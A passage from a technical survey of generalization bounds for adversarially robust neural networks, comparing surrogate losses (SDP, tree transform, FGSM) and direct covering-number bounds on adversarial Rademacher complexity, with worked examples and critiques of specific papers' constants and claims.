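This certifies the robust risk. Subtracting the robust training error R̃ₙ(f) from both ends gives a bound on the gap:

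R̃(f) − R̃ₙ(f) ≤ [R̂ₙ(f) − R̃ₙ(f)] + 2 Rad(Ĥ) + 3C √(log(2/δ) / 2n)

The bracketed term is the slack, the average amount by which the surrogate exceeds the adversarial loss on the training set. The complexity term does not control the slack. For example, a surrogate that equals C for every classifier and input satisfies the assumptions and has zero complexity, but its slack is as large as it can be.

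The same effect occurs with the tree transform in a small network. Let every input be 1 or −1, with the label equal to the input. Two hidden units with identity activations, input weights of 1, and output weights of 1.2 and −0.2 compute f(x) = x. An attacker with ε = 0.5 can reduce each margin from 1 to 0.5, so the adversarial ramp loss with γ = 0.5 is zero. The tree transform lowers the first unit and raises the second, so the margin is 1.2 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 and the surrogate loss is 0.4.

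Suppose n = 1,000,000, δ = 0.05, and the norm limits of the class equal this network's norms. The terms of Khim and Loh's bound are then:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Surrogate training loss | 0.400 |
| Complexity term | 0.023 |
| Confidence term | 0.004 |
| Upper limit on robust risk | 0.427 |
| Robust training loss | 0 |
| Upper limit on the robust gap | 0.427 |
| True robust gap | 0 |

More data would shrink the complexity and confidence terms but leave the 0.4 unchanged. The inequality would also hold if a classifier with the same surrogate figures had a robust loss of 0 on the training set and 0.4 on new examples, so it can't show whether a classifier has overfitted.

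Part of the looseness comes from a term that the derivation drops. The exact relation is

robust gap = surrogate gap + slack on the training set − slack on new data

In the example, the slack is 0.4 on both kinds of data, so it cancels. A proof that used this cancellation would have to show that the slack generalizes for every function in the class. Because the slack contains the adversarial loss, showing this would require some control over the complexity of the adversarial losses, which is the problem the surrogate was meant to avoid.

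### How far the objection holds

Xiao and colleagues are more careful in their appendix than in their table. In the appendix, they acknowledge that the tree transform bounds the robust risk but object that the bound "does not directly characterize" the gap. They also point out that the training term differs from the loss that adversarial training minimises in practice.

"Cannot" is too strong for surrogates that lie above the adversarial loss, because anyone can compute an upper limit on the slack. Since PGD only estimates R̃ₙ(f) from below, putting the PGD training error in its place can only make the bracket larger, and the inequality stays valid:

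R̃(f) − R̃ₙ(f) ≤ [R̂ₙ(f) − PGD training error] + 2 Rad(Ĥ) + 3C √(log(2/δ) / 2n)

This is a useful bound on the gap if both the bracket and the complexity term are small. For the tree transform, the bracket can be small after training on interval bounds but is likely to be large after ordinary adversarial training of a deep network. The objection therefore applies fully to the networks whose overfitting the theory was meant to explain. *On the generalization analysis of adversarial learning* makes a milder criticism, that an upper surrogate doesn't necessarily give a meaningful bound for the original loss. This is true for both the risk and the gap.

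One reply to Xiao and colleagues is that a user needs a bound on risk. Someone who deploys a classifier wants to know how often an attacker can make it fail on new inputs, and the gap alone doesn't give that figure. A bound on the ARC doesn't free that user from surrogates either, because nobody can compute its training term R̃ₙ(f) exactly for a large network. To get a number, the user has to replace it with an upper limit such as R̂ₙ(f):

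R̃(f) ≤ R̂ₙ(f) + 2 Rad(H̃) + 3C √(log(2/δ) / 2n)

Compared with the certificate above, only the complexity term has changed.

Someone who only wants a bound on the robust risk can avoid complexity terms by computing the certified error on a held-out test set. With 10,000 test examples, Hoeffding's inequality adds about 1.2 percentage points to that error at 95% confidence. The interval-trained MNIST network of Gowal and colleagues has a verified test error of 2.23% at ε = 0.1, so its robust risk is at most about 3.5%, provided that nobody used the test images to choose the network. Complexity bounds are mainly useful for explaining why training succeeds or fails to generalize, and for that purpose the generalization gap matters more than the risk.

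### The loss under a one-step attack

Some surrogates lie below the adversarial loss. The best known comes from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For a small perturbation δ, the loss rises by about g·δ. By the dual-norm argument, the largest value of g·δ under an ℓ∞ attack is ε‖g‖₁, and the attacker reaches it by moving every coordinate by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign:

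x_FGSM = x + ε sgn(g)

For an ℓ2 attack, the step is εg/‖g‖₂ instead. The attack needs one gradient, and computing the resulting loss takes one more pass through the network.

For a linear classifier with a loss that falls as the margin grows, this single step is the worst perturbation. For a network it is only one of the perturbations in the ball, so the FGSM loss is at most the adversarial loss. Writing R_F for the expected FGSM loss on a new example, we have

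R̃(f) = R_F(f) + [R̃(f) − R_F(f)]

A generalization bound for the FGSM loss limits R_F(f) but gives no upper limit on the bracket, which is the extra loss that the best attacker can cause on new examples. With a surrogate above the adversarial loss, the correction affected only the gap and could be checked on the training set. Here the correction is part of the risk itself and depends on unseen data. Limiting it requires an upper bound on the adversarial loss, which is another surrogate from above. The same would be true of a generalization bound for the ten-step PGD loss.

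The network f(x) = ρ(x) + 3ρ(−x) − 0.2, with ρ the ReLU, has a score of −0.18 at x = 0.02, so it correctly classifies an example there with label −1. The slope at that point is positive, so FGSM with ε = 0.1 moves the input to 0.12, where the score is −0.08 and the classification is still correct. Moving the input to −0.08 instead gives a score of 0.04, and the network misclassifies it. If every example with label −1 is at 0.02, the FGSM error on that class is zero and the adversarial error is 100%. PGD from a random starting point finds the perturbation to −0.08 whenever it starts to the left of zero, which happens 40% of the time. Ten random starts all miss it in about 0.6% of cases.

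Something similar, called catastrophic overfitting, happens in practice. A network trained only on FGSM examples can classify them almost perfectly while its accuracy under PGD falls to nearly zero.

### Gao and Wang's bounds

In *Theoretical investigation of generalization bounds for adversarial learning of deep neural networks*, Gao and Wang (2021) bounded the Rademacher complexity of deep networks under FGSM. Their bound depends on the spectral norms and ranks of the weight matrices, and it doesn't grow with depth when the matrices are low-rank and their spectral norms are normalised. They also proved that the Rademacher complexity under FGSM is at least as large as the ordinary Rademacher complexity, and tested the results on synthetic data.

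In the Purdue University doctoral thesis *Adversarial Learning on Robustness and Generative Models*, Gao explains where the depth independence comes from. If a weight matrix has rank r, everything after it depends on only r numbers. If the spectral norms are also limited, the later layers form a Lipschitz function of those r numbers, however many layers there are. One can therefore treat the deep network as a shallow one followed by a Lipschitz function of r variables. This helps only if r is small, because the logarithm of the number of functions needed to cover all Lipschitz functions of r variables to within ζ grows like (1/ζ)^r.

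Using the known attack formula removes the maximum, but the attacked input then depends on the network's gradient. The proof must therefore show that FGSM changes an input in similar ways for two networks with similar weights. This requires the gradient to change gradually with the weights, as it does for smooth activations but not for ReLU. The gradient must also stay away from zero, where its sign flips.

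According to Xiao and colleagues, the analysis assumes |∇ℓ(f(x), y)| ≥ κ for all x in the domain, and κ appears in the denominator of the final bound. They object that this condition may fail in practice and the bound becomes infinite as κ approaches zero. The problem is worse for well-trained networks. With the cross-entropy loss (in natural logarithms) and a margin of 10, the slope of the loss is about 0.000045, so κ is at most that number times the size of the score's gradient. The slope doesn't affect the attack, because with two classes FGSM uses only the signs of the score's gradient.

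If the lower limit κ applies to the size of every partial derivative and the gradient is continuous, no partial derivative can change sign in the domain. The loss then always rises or always falls along each coordinate, so the worst perturbation is the corner that FGSM chooses, and the bound covers every ℓ∞ attack. But such a network is as restricted as those for which the tree transform is exact. If κ limits only the length of the gradient, individual partial derivatives can still change sign, and a stronger attack can do more damage than FGSM. FGSM can also fail if the gradient is not continuous. In the ReLU example above, the slope has size at least 1 wherever it exists, but it jumps from −3 to 1 at zero.

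*On the generalization analysis of adversarial learning* lists this work among analyses with unrealistic assumptions, but Xiao and colleagues call the FGSM loss a "more meaningful" surrogate than the earlier ones. The FGSM loss is closer to what adversarial training computes, but unlike the SDP and tree surrogates, it gives no guarantee against other attacks.

### Unfolding networks

Kouni (2025), in *Adversarial Generalization of Unfolding (Model-based) Networks*, used a one-step attack to study networks that reconstruct signals. Compressed sensing recovers a signal x of d numbers from fewer than d noisy measurements z = Ax + e. This is possible if some transform W makes the signal sparse, so that most entries of Wx are near zero. A standard algorithm, ADMM, alternates linear steps with soft-thresholding, which moves every number towards zero by a fixed amount and sets the small ones to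 zero. An unfolding network turns L iterations of the algorithm into L layers and learns W from data. Kouni analyses ADMM-DAD, an unfolding network whose layers all share one matrix W with N > d rows.

The attacker perturbs the measurements by at most ε in ℓ2 norm to increase the squared reconstruction error. Kouni defines the adversarial error as the maximum over such perturbations, then replaces that maximum with the error at a single ℓ2 gradient step. The resulting loss is smaller than the adversarial loss, even for a linear decoder. Suppose the current error is (1, 0) and a perturbation (δ₁, δ₂) changes it to (1 + δ₁, 3δ₂). With ε = 1, the gradient step is (1, 0) and gives a squared error of 4, while the perturbation (0, 1) gives 10.

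The proof treats the attacked network as a function of W. If two matrices are close, the attacked outputs are close too, up to a Lipschitz constant Lip. A cover of the permitted matrices then gives a cover of the attacked networks, and Dudley's integral leads to a bound on the generalization gap for this attack of order

√(Nd/n) · √(log(e(1 + 2√β · Lip/(√n · B_out)))) + √(2 log(4/δ) / n)

where √β limits the spectral norm of W and B_out limits the length of the output. (The printed theorem has the exponential function in place of the constant e, which would cancel the logarithm.) Lip grows exponentially with L and linearly with ε, but the logarithm reduces both effects.

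Kouni compares the new bound with bounds proportional to ε times a product of the layers' spectral norms, and concludes that the new one is tighter in depth and attack radius. But the comparison leaves out the factor √(Nd/n), the square root of the number of learned parameters per training example. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, where d = 1,024, N = 10,240 and n = 50,000, this factor is 14.5. If the outputs can have norms as large as the images' norms, the bound with the constants from the proof is more than 100 times the largest possible squared error.

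The assumptions again include a gradient of length at least κ. This excludes perfect decoders, because the gradient of the squared error is zero when the reconstruction is perfect. A small κ loosens this bound less than Gao and Wang's because κ is inside the logarithm. The jump in the slope of soft-thresholding from 0 to 1 is a harder problem. Kouni specifies the slope at the threshold, but that doesn't remove the jump. A tiny change in W can push a value across the threshold, change the gradient's direction, and move the attacked input by a finite distance. The Lipschitz claim therefore seems to need an extra condition that keeps values away from the threshold.

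Kouni summarises the theorem's bound as growing like √(NL log(1+ε)/n). This can't be right for small ε, because it would make the ordinary generalization gap zero at ε = 0. The logarithm of a constant that is exponential in L and linear in ε is the sum of a term in L and a term in log(1+ε), so the rate should be √(N(L + log(1+ε))/n), with a constant on each term. The bound then barely depends on the attack radius ε.

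Kouni trained and tested the networks under attack on greyscale versions of CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. The measured gap rose with ε and with the number of layers, which Kouni reads as confirmation of the growth rate. For ten layers, raising ε from 0.01 to 1 increased the gap 6-fold on CIFAR-10 and 27-fold on SVHN. The published rate predicts an 8-fold increase and the corrected one almost none. The results are consistent with an upper bound this large but don't confirm its form. The gap grew in a similar way when these networks faced ten-step PGD, but this doesn't follow from the theorem.

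Kouni also compares ADMM-DAD with ISTA-net, an unfolding network that learns an orthogonal transform. These are the CIFAR-10 results under the one-step attack, for ten layers:

| | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADMM-DAD, test error under attack | 0.020 | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| ADMM-DAD, gap | 0.00002 | 0.00004 | 0.00012 |
| ISTA-net, test error under attack | 0.023 | 0.047 | 0.229 |
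| ISTA-net, gap | 0.0070 | 0.0055 | 0.0015 |

As the attack grows stronger, ISTA-net's gap shrinks to about a fifth while its error rises tenfold. If we judged the network only by a bound on its gap, it would look best at the radius where its error is highest.

### The three surrogates compared

The SDP entries assume the corrected matrix Q, and the cost of the tree transform assumes that one computes it with intervals.

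| | SDP relaxation | Tree transform | FGSM loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Never below the adversarial loss | Never below the adversarial loss | Never above the adversarial loss |
| Networks covered | One hidden ReLU layer | Any depth, with non-decreasing 1-Lipschitz activations that map zero to zero | Any depth; Gao and Wang's depth-independent bound needs low-rank weights, limited spectral norms and gradients away from zero |
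| Cost | One semidefinite program per class and sign, shared by all inputs | About two ordinary passes per input | One gradient and one further pass per input |
| Guarantee for robust risk | Surrogate training error plus complexity, for ℓ∞ attacks | Surrogate training error plus complexity, for any p-norm attack | None in general; the bound covers the risk under FGSM |
| Guarantee for the robust gap | Only after adding the training slack | Only after adding the training slack | None in general; the bound covers the gap under FGSM |

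## How can the adversarial loss itself be bounded for a network?

A proof that bounds the complexity of the adversarial losses directly, without a surrogate, has to deal with worst-case inputs that have no formula. Awasthi and colleagues did this for networks with one hidden layer in 2020, and two later groups did so for networks of any depth. Their proofs for networks all use the fact that a small change in the weights cannot change the worst-case loss by much, even though it can move the worst-case input a long way.

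### How the worst input depends on every layer

A small change in a network's second layer can completely change the values that the first layer passes on under attack. One example is the network f(x) = v₁ρ(x) + v₂ρ(−x), where ρ is the ReLU, at the input x = 0 with label −1, so that the attacker wants f to be high. With ε = 0.1 and output weights (1, 0.99), the worst input is 0.1, where the two hidden units have the values (0.1, 0). With the same first layer and output weights (0.99, 1.01), the worst input is −0.1, and the hidden values are (0, 0.1).

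This breaks the peeling proof, which removes the last layer by rearranging a sum. If the last layer has weights vⱼ and receives the features gⱼ(x), then

Σᵢ σᵢ Σⱼ vⱼgⱼ(xᵢ) = Σⱼ vⱼ [ Σᵢ σᵢgⱼ(xᵢ) ]

Without an attack, the bracket does not depend on v, so it concerns only a network with one layer fewer. Under attack, the worst input x*ᵢ replaces xᵢ and depends on v, so the bracket evaluates the smaller network at inputs chosen to attack the larger one. As Xiao and colleagues point out, these are generally not the smaller network's own worst inputs, so its adversarial Rademacher complexity (ARC) does not appear in the calculation.

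Covering proofs also rely on fixed inputs to each layer. A second difficulty is that an ordinary covering proof compares two networks f and f′ through the difference |f(xᵢ) − f′(xᵢ)| at the same point, whereas an attacker uses a different input against each.

### A single ReLU unit

For one ReLU unit, the worst input still has a formula. Because ρ never decreases, the best attack on the unit is the best attack on the linear score inside it, and the worst-case margin is

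yρ(w·x − yε‖w‖_{r*})

As in the linear case, the attack is bounded in the r-norm, r* is the dual exponent, and the weights have p-norm at most W. Write Δ for the dimension factor found there, the larger of 1 and d^(1 − 1/r − 1/p). The upper bound of Awasthi and colleagues is

Rad(G̃) ≤ Rad_T(F) + εWΔ/(2√n)

where G̃ is the class of worst-case margins of a single unit. Rad_T(F) is the ordinary complexity of the linear scores with some examples left out of the sum, namely those with label +1 and r-norm at most ε. The attacker can move such an example to the origin, where every unit outputs 0. Its worst-case margin is therefore 0 for all weights, and it cannot help the class to match random signs.

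The lower bound also depends on the data:

Rad(G̃) ≥ (W/(2√2·n)) · max over ‖s‖ₚ = 1 of √( Σᵢ (s·xᵢ − εyᵢ‖s‖_{r*})² )

The sum includes only the examples on which a unit with weights s is still active after the attack. In the proof, w is written as a length times a direction s. For given signs, the best length is W if the outputs in that direction correlate positively with the signs, and 0 otherwise. This leaves half of the average absolute correlation, which Khintchine's inequality bounds from below by the square root of the sum of squares.

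Awasthi and colleagues also derive a lower bound that contains Δ. It holds if, on many examples, the unit stays active by a margin that is a fixed proportion of the attack. Their printed formula multiplies Δ by the number of such examples, but the line before it has the square root of that number. Without the square root, the bound would not shrink as n grows and would contradict the upper bound.

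They leave open how often the condition holds, but examples with label −1 settle the matter. Choose s so that ‖s‖_{r*} has its largest value, Δ. For at least half of the examples with label −1, either s or −s gives a score of zero or more before the attack, and the attack raises that score by εΔ. If half of all examples have label −1, at least n/4 examples each contribute (εΔ)² or more to the sum. Hence

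Rad(G̃) ≥ εWΔ/(4√2·√n)

A single unit therefore has the same unavoidable dimension factor as a linear classifier. Its score is never negative, so it cannot give an example with label −1 a positive margin and is not a useful classifier by itself.

### One hidden layer

Now let the network have h hidden units, f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼρ(wⱼ·x). The output weights have 1-norm at most Λ, each wⱼ has p-norm at most W, and each input has r-norm at most B. The activation ρ may be any 1-Lipschitz function that maps zero to zero. For the worst-case margins of this class, Awasthi and colleagues prove

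Rad(F̃) ≤ (WΛΔ(B + ε)/√n) · (1 + √(d(h+1) log(36n)))

(The theorem in the main text has log(36) and the version in the appendix has log(9n), but the proof gives log(36n). The proof also counts d output weights when there are h, so d(h+1) should be h(d+1), the number of weights in the network.)

The proof replaces the infinite class with a finite one by covering the permitted values of v, and of each wⱼ, with a grid. The grid is fine enough that every weight vector has a grid point within a fraction 1/(2√n) of the permitted norm. The proof must then show that a network f and the nearest grid network f′ have similar worst-case margins. Suppose f has the larger worst-case margin, and let x′ be the worst input for f′. The attacker could have chosen x′ against f too, so the worst-case margin of f is at most its margin at x′. The two worst-case margins therefore differ by at most the difference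 between the two networks' margins at x′.

At a fixed input, similar weights give similar outputs, so replacing f with f′ adds an error of at most WΛΔ(B + ε)/√n. This error accounts for the 1 in the bound. The rest comes from applying Massart's lemma for finite classes to the grid, which contains about (6√n)^(h(d+1)) networks.

The argument requires only a limit on the norm of x′, not a formula for x′ itself, but the resulting bound grows with the number of weights. Choosing a suitable norm p can reduce Δ to 1, as for linear classifiers, but the factor √(dh) remains. Awasthi and colleagues call the dependence on the number of units "problematic" because a wide network then needs far more data.

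### A bound that depends on the data

To remove this factor, Awasthi and colleagues study the worst perturbation of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network. They first show that some worst perturbation has norm exactly ε if ‖x‖ᵣ ≥ ε or if there are fewer hidden units than the d input coordinates. The network is piecewise linear, so it has a lowest point strictly inside the ball only if d units with linearly independent weights all switch on or off there. Without bias terms, they can do this only at the origin, which lies strictly inside the ball only if ‖x‖ᵣ < ε.

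The worst input divides the hidden units into those with a positive score (P), a zero score (Z) and a negative score (N). If 1 < r < ∞ and ‖x‖ᵣ ≥ ε, these three sets determine the worst perturbation. For an ℓ2 attack, the perturbation has an explicit formula with two parts. The first part cancels the component of x in the span of the weight vectors in Z, which puts those units exactly at zero. The second part uses the rest of the radius to move in the steepest direction for the units in P that keeps the units in Z at zero.

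For a given network, one can now group the training examples according to the sets (P, Z, N) they produce. Let Π be the largest number of groups that any network in the class produces, and let C be the number of different groupings that can occur over all networks. For 1 < r < ∞ and inputs with r-norm at least ε, the resulting bound is

Rad(F̃) ≤ (WΛΔ(B + ε)/√n) · C√Π

where B now limits the p*-norm of the inputs, with p* the dual exponent of p. The numbers d and h no longer appear, apart from the d in Δ.

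They may still matter, though, because C can be very large. Suppose the network has one hidden unit, the sample consists of ten orthogonal inputs of length 1, and an ℓ2 attack has ε = 0.1. For each of the 2¹⁰ patterns of active and inactive examples, some weight vector produces that pattern with a wide enough margin that the attack does not change it. These patterns give 512 different groupings, so C is at least 512. This lower bound doubles with each additional orthogonal input as long as the number of inputs, n, stays below 100.

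The main text discusses only Π. It introduces adversarial shattering, which measures how many hidden units the attacked examples can divide in every possible way. Under further assumptions this number is of order 1/ε², which would limit Π to about h^(1/ε²), up to a constant in the exponent. With h = 100, ε = 0.1 and a constant of 1, this limit is 10²⁰⁰, but Π can never exceed n anyway. Awasthi and colleagues present this as an approach towards dimension-independent bounds. For now, the usable bound is the explicit one with √(dh).

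### Enlarging the training sample

In their July 2022 conference paper *On the generalization analysis of adversarial learning*, Waleed Mustafa, Yunwen Lei and Marius Kloft instead make the inputs fixed again by listing in advance every input the attacker might use, up to a small error.

Suppose that changing the perturbation by a small amount t changes the loss by at most τt, for every example and every network in the class. We can then choose a finite grid of perturbations such that every permitted perturbation lies within ζ/(2τ) of a grid point. Restricting the attacker to this grid lowers the maximum loss on any example by at most ζ/2. An enlarged sample then pairs every training example with every grid perturbation. If two networks' ordinary losses differ by at most ζ/2 at every point of this sample, their maximum losses over the grid also differ by at most ζ/2. The two errors add up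 to at most ζ, so a cover of the ordinary losses on the enlarged sample to within ζ/2 gives a cover of the adversarial losses on the original sample to within ζ.

The points in the enlarged sample don't depend on the weights, so the usual layer-by-layer arguments apply again. But the cover must now control the largest difference over all points, not the root-mean-square difference used so far. The attacker looks for the most damaging perturbation, and an average over a large grid could hide a big difference at that point.

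Write N_∞(ζ/2) for the number of functions in such a cover. For a loss with values between 0 and 1, Mustafa and colleagues obtain

R̃(f) ≤ R̃ₙ(f) + min over α > 0 of [ 8α + (24/√n) ∫ from α to 1 of √(log N_∞(ζ/2)) dζ ] + 3√(log(2/δ) / 2n)

with probability at least 1 − δ, for every f in the class. The training term is the actual adversarial loss, with no surrogate.

For an attack on all d coordinates, the number of grid points grows exponentially with d. The bound grows much more slowly, because for many classes log N_∞ grows only with the logarithm of the sample size. Suppose log N_∞ is proportional to that logarithm, and take n = 60,000 images of 784 pixels. If ten values per pixel are enough, an ℓ∞ attack needs a grid of 10⁷⁸⁴ perturbations. Including every perturbed copy of every image raises the natural logarithm of the sample size from 11 to about 1,816. The bound depends on the square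 root of this logarithm, which rises about 13-fold.

The method also covers attacks other than adding a small vector, such as rotating an image or changing it in the frequency domain. A rotation by a few degrees can change single pixels by their whole range, so no small ℓ∞ ball contains it. But the attacker controls only one number, the angle. A grid from −30° to 30° in steps of 0.01° has 6,001 points, and under the same assumption it increases the square root by about a third. In this method, an attack's effect on the bound depends mostly on how many numbers the attacker can choose. For this reason, Mustafa and colleagues suggest projecting inputs onto a low-dimensional surface.

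For linear classifiers, one can compare the result with the exact one. With K classes, margin γ, a weight matrix of Frobenius norm at most Λ and inputs of 2-norm at most B, the complexity term under an ℓ∞ attack is a constant times

(Λ(B + ε√d)/(γ√n)) · log(n) · √(log of the enlarged sample size)

The first √d also appears in the exact result, but the second, which comes from the last factor, does not. Under an ℓ2 attack, the first √d disappears and the second remains, even though the exact complexity has no dimension factor. For a linear classifier on 784-pixel images, the general method's bound is therefore looser than the exact result by a factor of at least 28.

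K appears only inside the logarithm, whereas the multi-class linear bounds of Khim and Loh and of Yin and colleagues grow like K and K^(3/2), respectively. For networks, Mustafa and colleagues report a bound that depends logarithmically on the number of units, compared with the square root in the bound of Awasthi and colleagues. Such comparisons depend on which norms one holds fixed, since the norm of a weight matrix can grow with the width.

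The same paper also gives fast-rate bounds, which it describes as the first for adversarial deep learning. These bounds require a smooth loss and shrink roughly like 1/n rather than 1/√n when the training error is close to zero, as it can be after adversarial training of a large network.

### One input for comparing two networks

Xiao and colleagues return to the comparison of two networks at a common input and state it for any loss. Let h₁ and h₂ be the ordinary losses of two networks, and let h̃₁ and h̃₂ be their adversarial losses. If the losses are continuous in the input and the set of permitted inputs is closed and bounded, then for every example some permitted input x̄ satisfies

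|h̃₁(x, y) − h̃₂(x, y)| ≤ |h₁(x̄, y) − h₂(x̄, y)|

This is their Lemma 5, and they call x̄ an intermediate adversarial example. The proof is short. Suppose h̃₁(x, y) is the larger of the two adversarial losses, and let x̄ be the worst input for the first network. Then h̃₁(x, y) = h₁(x̄, y). The attacker could also have used x̄ against the second network, so h̃₂(x, y) ≥ h₂(x̄, y). Subtracting gives

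0 ≤ h̃₁(x, y) − h̃₂(x, y) ≤ h₁(x̄, y) − h₂(x̄, y)

If the second adversarial loss is the larger one, the roles are reversed.

In the two-unit network at the start of this section, changing the output weights moved the worst input from 0.1 to −0.1 but raised the highest score only from 0.1 to 0.101. The second network has the higher value, so x̄ = −0.1. At x̄ the two networks' scores are 0.099 and 0.101. They differ by 0.002, which is at least as large as the 0.001 rise in the highest score.

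The lemma gives a cover in one dimension. For f(x) = wx with |w| ≤ M and |x| ≤ B, two weights that differ by at most ζ/(B + ε) give worst-case margins that differ by at most ζ, because the perturbed input x̄ satisfies |x̄| ≤ B + ε. A grid of about M(B + ε)/ζ weights is therefore enough, compared with MB/ζ without an attacker. For M = B = 1, ζ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the grid has eleven weights instead of ten.

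### Covering the weights of a deep network

The point x̄ depends on all the weights of both networks, so the lemma alone does not provide the fixed inputs that layer-by-layer covers need. Xiao and colleagues avoid this problem in their Lemma 6 by covering the weight matrices instead of the layers' outputs, since a cover of a set of matrices doesn't involve any inputs.

Suppose the weight matrix Wⱼ of each layer j has Frobenius norm at most Mⱼ, the activation ρ is 1-Lipschitz with ρ(0) = 0, and the attack is an ℓ2 attack. For each layer, we choose a finite set of matrices such that every permitted Wⱼ is within δⱼ of one of them. Given a network f, we form f′ by replacing each matrix with the nearest one in its layer's finite set. By Lemma 5, f and f′ share a common input x̄ᵢ for each training example. We then bound |f(x̄ᵢ) − f′(x̄ᵢ)| by swapping the matrices one at a time, starting with the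 first layer.

When layer j changes, the signal that reaches it has length at most M₁⋯Mⱼ₋₁(B + ε). Changing the matrix by δⱼ alters that layer's output by at most δⱼ times this length, and the later layers multiply the alteration by at most Mⱼ₊₁⋯M_L. Adding up the L swaps gives

|f(x̄ᵢ) − f′(x̄ᵢ)| ≤ (B + ε) · M₁⋯M_L · Σⱼ δⱼ/Mⱼ

The right-hand side depends on x̄ᵢ only through the limit B + ε on its length, so it no longer matters how the attacker chose the point.

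To keep the total error at ζ, give each layer an equal share of it. A matrix with hⱼ rows and hⱼ₋₁ columns contains hⱼhⱼ₋₁ numbers, and a ball of such matrices with radius Mⱼ has a cover of at most (3Mⱼ/δⱼ)^(hⱼhⱼ₋₁) elements. Multiplying the sizes of the covers gives

log N(ζ) ≤ (Σⱼ hⱼhⱼ₋₁) · log( 3L · M₁⋯M_L(B + ε)/ζ )

Dudley's integral turns this into Theorem 7. For two classes and a 1-Lipschitz loss, the theorem states that

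Rad(H̃) ≤ (24/√n) · (B + ε) · M₁⋯M_L · √( (Σⱼ hⱼhⱼ₋₁) · log(3L) )

The steps of the printed proof give a constant of 48, not the stated 24, but the theorem is still correct for losses that depend on the margin. Applying Dudley's integral to the worst-case margins, whose size is at most M₁⋯M_L(B + ε), and then using the contraction inequality improves the factor 24√(log(3L)) to 12√(log(3L) + 1).

For activations that are K_ρ-Lipschitz, the bound gains a factor of K_ρ^(L−1). Unlike the tree transform, the theorem does not require non-decreasing activations, so it covers GELU and Swish, whose Lipschitz constants are only slightly above 1.

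For attacks in other p-norms, the theorem measures B in the p-norm and includes a factor of max(1, d^(1/2 − 1/p)), which is √d for an ℓ∞ attack. This is looser than necessary because the proof uses only the 2-norm of the attacked input. For 784-pixel images with a root-mean-square brightness of 0.3, a brightest pixel of 1, and ε = 0.1, the theorem bounds that norm by 28 × 1.1 = 30.8. The clean image has a 2-norm of 8.4 and the attack adds at most 2.8, so a bound of 11.2 would be enough.

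With K classes and the ramp loss, the constant becomes 48/γ, and K affects the bound through the size and norm of the last layer. For a network with 784 inputs and 100 hidden units, increasing the outputs from one to ten adds about 1% more weights.

### Which bound for deep networks came first?

Xiao and colleagues (preprint 2022, journal article 2026) claim to give the first bound on the ARC of deep networks. The earlier bounds they describe for the adversarial loss itself cover networks of at most two layers. They do not cite Mustafa and colleagues, who claim the first bounds for deep networks that apply "to the adversarial loss directly, not a surrogate".

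The two claims are hard to reconcile. The conference paper bounds ARC by bounding the covering number of the adversarial losses and inserting that bound into Dudley's integral. One could say that its theorem is about the generalization gap and that Xiao and colleagues were the first to state a bound on ARC itself, but the distinction is narrow. The order of discovery is less clear, since Mustafa and colleagues list a 2021 work by "Xiao et al." among earlier Rademacher analyses, and this may be an early version of Xiao and colleagues' paper.

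Awasthi and colleagues had already used a proof that compares two networks at one network's worst input and covers the weights. The reduction to an enlarged sample relies on a similar fact, that the maxima of two functions differ by no more than the largest difference between the functions. Xiao and colleagues extend the weight-covering argument to any depth and replace the single grid with Dudley's series of covers, which removes the factor √(log n).

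### The bounds for a network with 100 hidden units

Consider a two-class problem with n = 60,000 images of d = 784 pixels, a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100 units, an ℓ2 attack and a 1-Lipschitz loss. The network has 784 × 100 + 100 = 78,500 weights. The square root of 78,500 × log 6 is 375, so Theorem 7 gives

Rad(H̃) ≤ 24 × 375/√60,000 · (B + ε)M₁M₂ ≈ 36.7(B + ε)M₁M₂

For the ramp loss, the uniform bound contains 2/γ times this number. As in the bound of Yin and colleagues, γ must be below the largest possible margin, which here is BM₁M₂. The complexity part is therefore at least 73 for any choice of weights, so the bound is vacuous.

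The next table compares this with the bound of Awasthi and colleagues for p = 2. Its last column gives the sample size at which the complexity part could first fall below 1 if every image had the largest margin the norms allow.

| Bound | Complexity term at n = 60,000 | Training examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Awasthi and colleagues, one hidden layer | 4.4(B + ε)WΛ | about 6 million |
| Xiao and colleagues, Theorem 7 as printed | 36.7(B + ε)M₁M₂ | about 324 million |
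| Theorem 7 with the improved constant | 22.9(B + ε)M₁M₂ | about 126 million |

The difference in norms does not favour Theorem 7. In a ReLU network, multiplying a unit's input weights by a positive number and dividing its output weight by the same number leaves the function unchanged. If the units are rescaled in this way so that all the vectors wⱼ have the same length, WΛ is at most M₁M₂.

Xiao and colleagues describe their bound as "strictly tighter" than the earlier one for two-layer networks because it lacks the factor √(log n). This is true of the growth rates if the norms are treated as equal. With the constants included, their bound as printed in Theorem 7 is smaller than the earlier one only when n exceeds about 10⁴⁴⁶.

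Both bounds depend on network size mainly through the square root of the number of weights. For Theorem 7 to be informative, n must be at least 2,304 × log(3L) times the number of weights, a factor of about 4,100 for two layers and more for deeper networks. Deep networks usually have more weights than training examples, so they fall far short of this requirement.

The attack contributes little to this looseness. The radius ε appears only in the sum B + ε, so an ℓ2 attack with ε = B/10 raises the bound by 10%. The looseness comes from covering the weights, as applying Theorem 7 to a linear classifier shows. Xiao and colleagues write that their method recovers the known bound for linear functions, but this holds only in one dimension. In d dimensions, the size of the weight cover has an exponent of d, which adds a factor of √d that is absent from the exact result for ℓ2 attacks. For 784 pixels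 and weights of 2-norm at most M, Theorem 7 gives a bound of about 704(B + ε)M/√n, whereas the true complexity is at most (B + ε/2)M/√n.

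## Must robust bounds be looser than ordinary ones?

The bound in Theorem 7 grows with the square root of the number of weights, whereas the leading bounds for ordinary training do not depend on that number. In *Bridging the Gap*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2024) removed most of this difference by finding a smaller cover of the weight matrices. Their bound still contains a factor of √d under an ℓ∞ attack, and for some choices of norm this factor is unavoidable.

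### Where the extra factors came from

Two ordinary bounds serve as benchmarks. Apart from constants and logarithms, each equals B/√n times a size factor:

- Golowich and colleagues (2018) have √L · M₁⋯M_L, where Mⱼ limits the Frobenius norm of layer j.
- Bartlett and colleagues (2017) have s₁⋯s_L · (Σ (bⱼ/sⱼ)^(2/3))^(3/2), where sⱼ limits the spectral norm of layer j and bⱼ limits the sum of the 2-norms of its rows.

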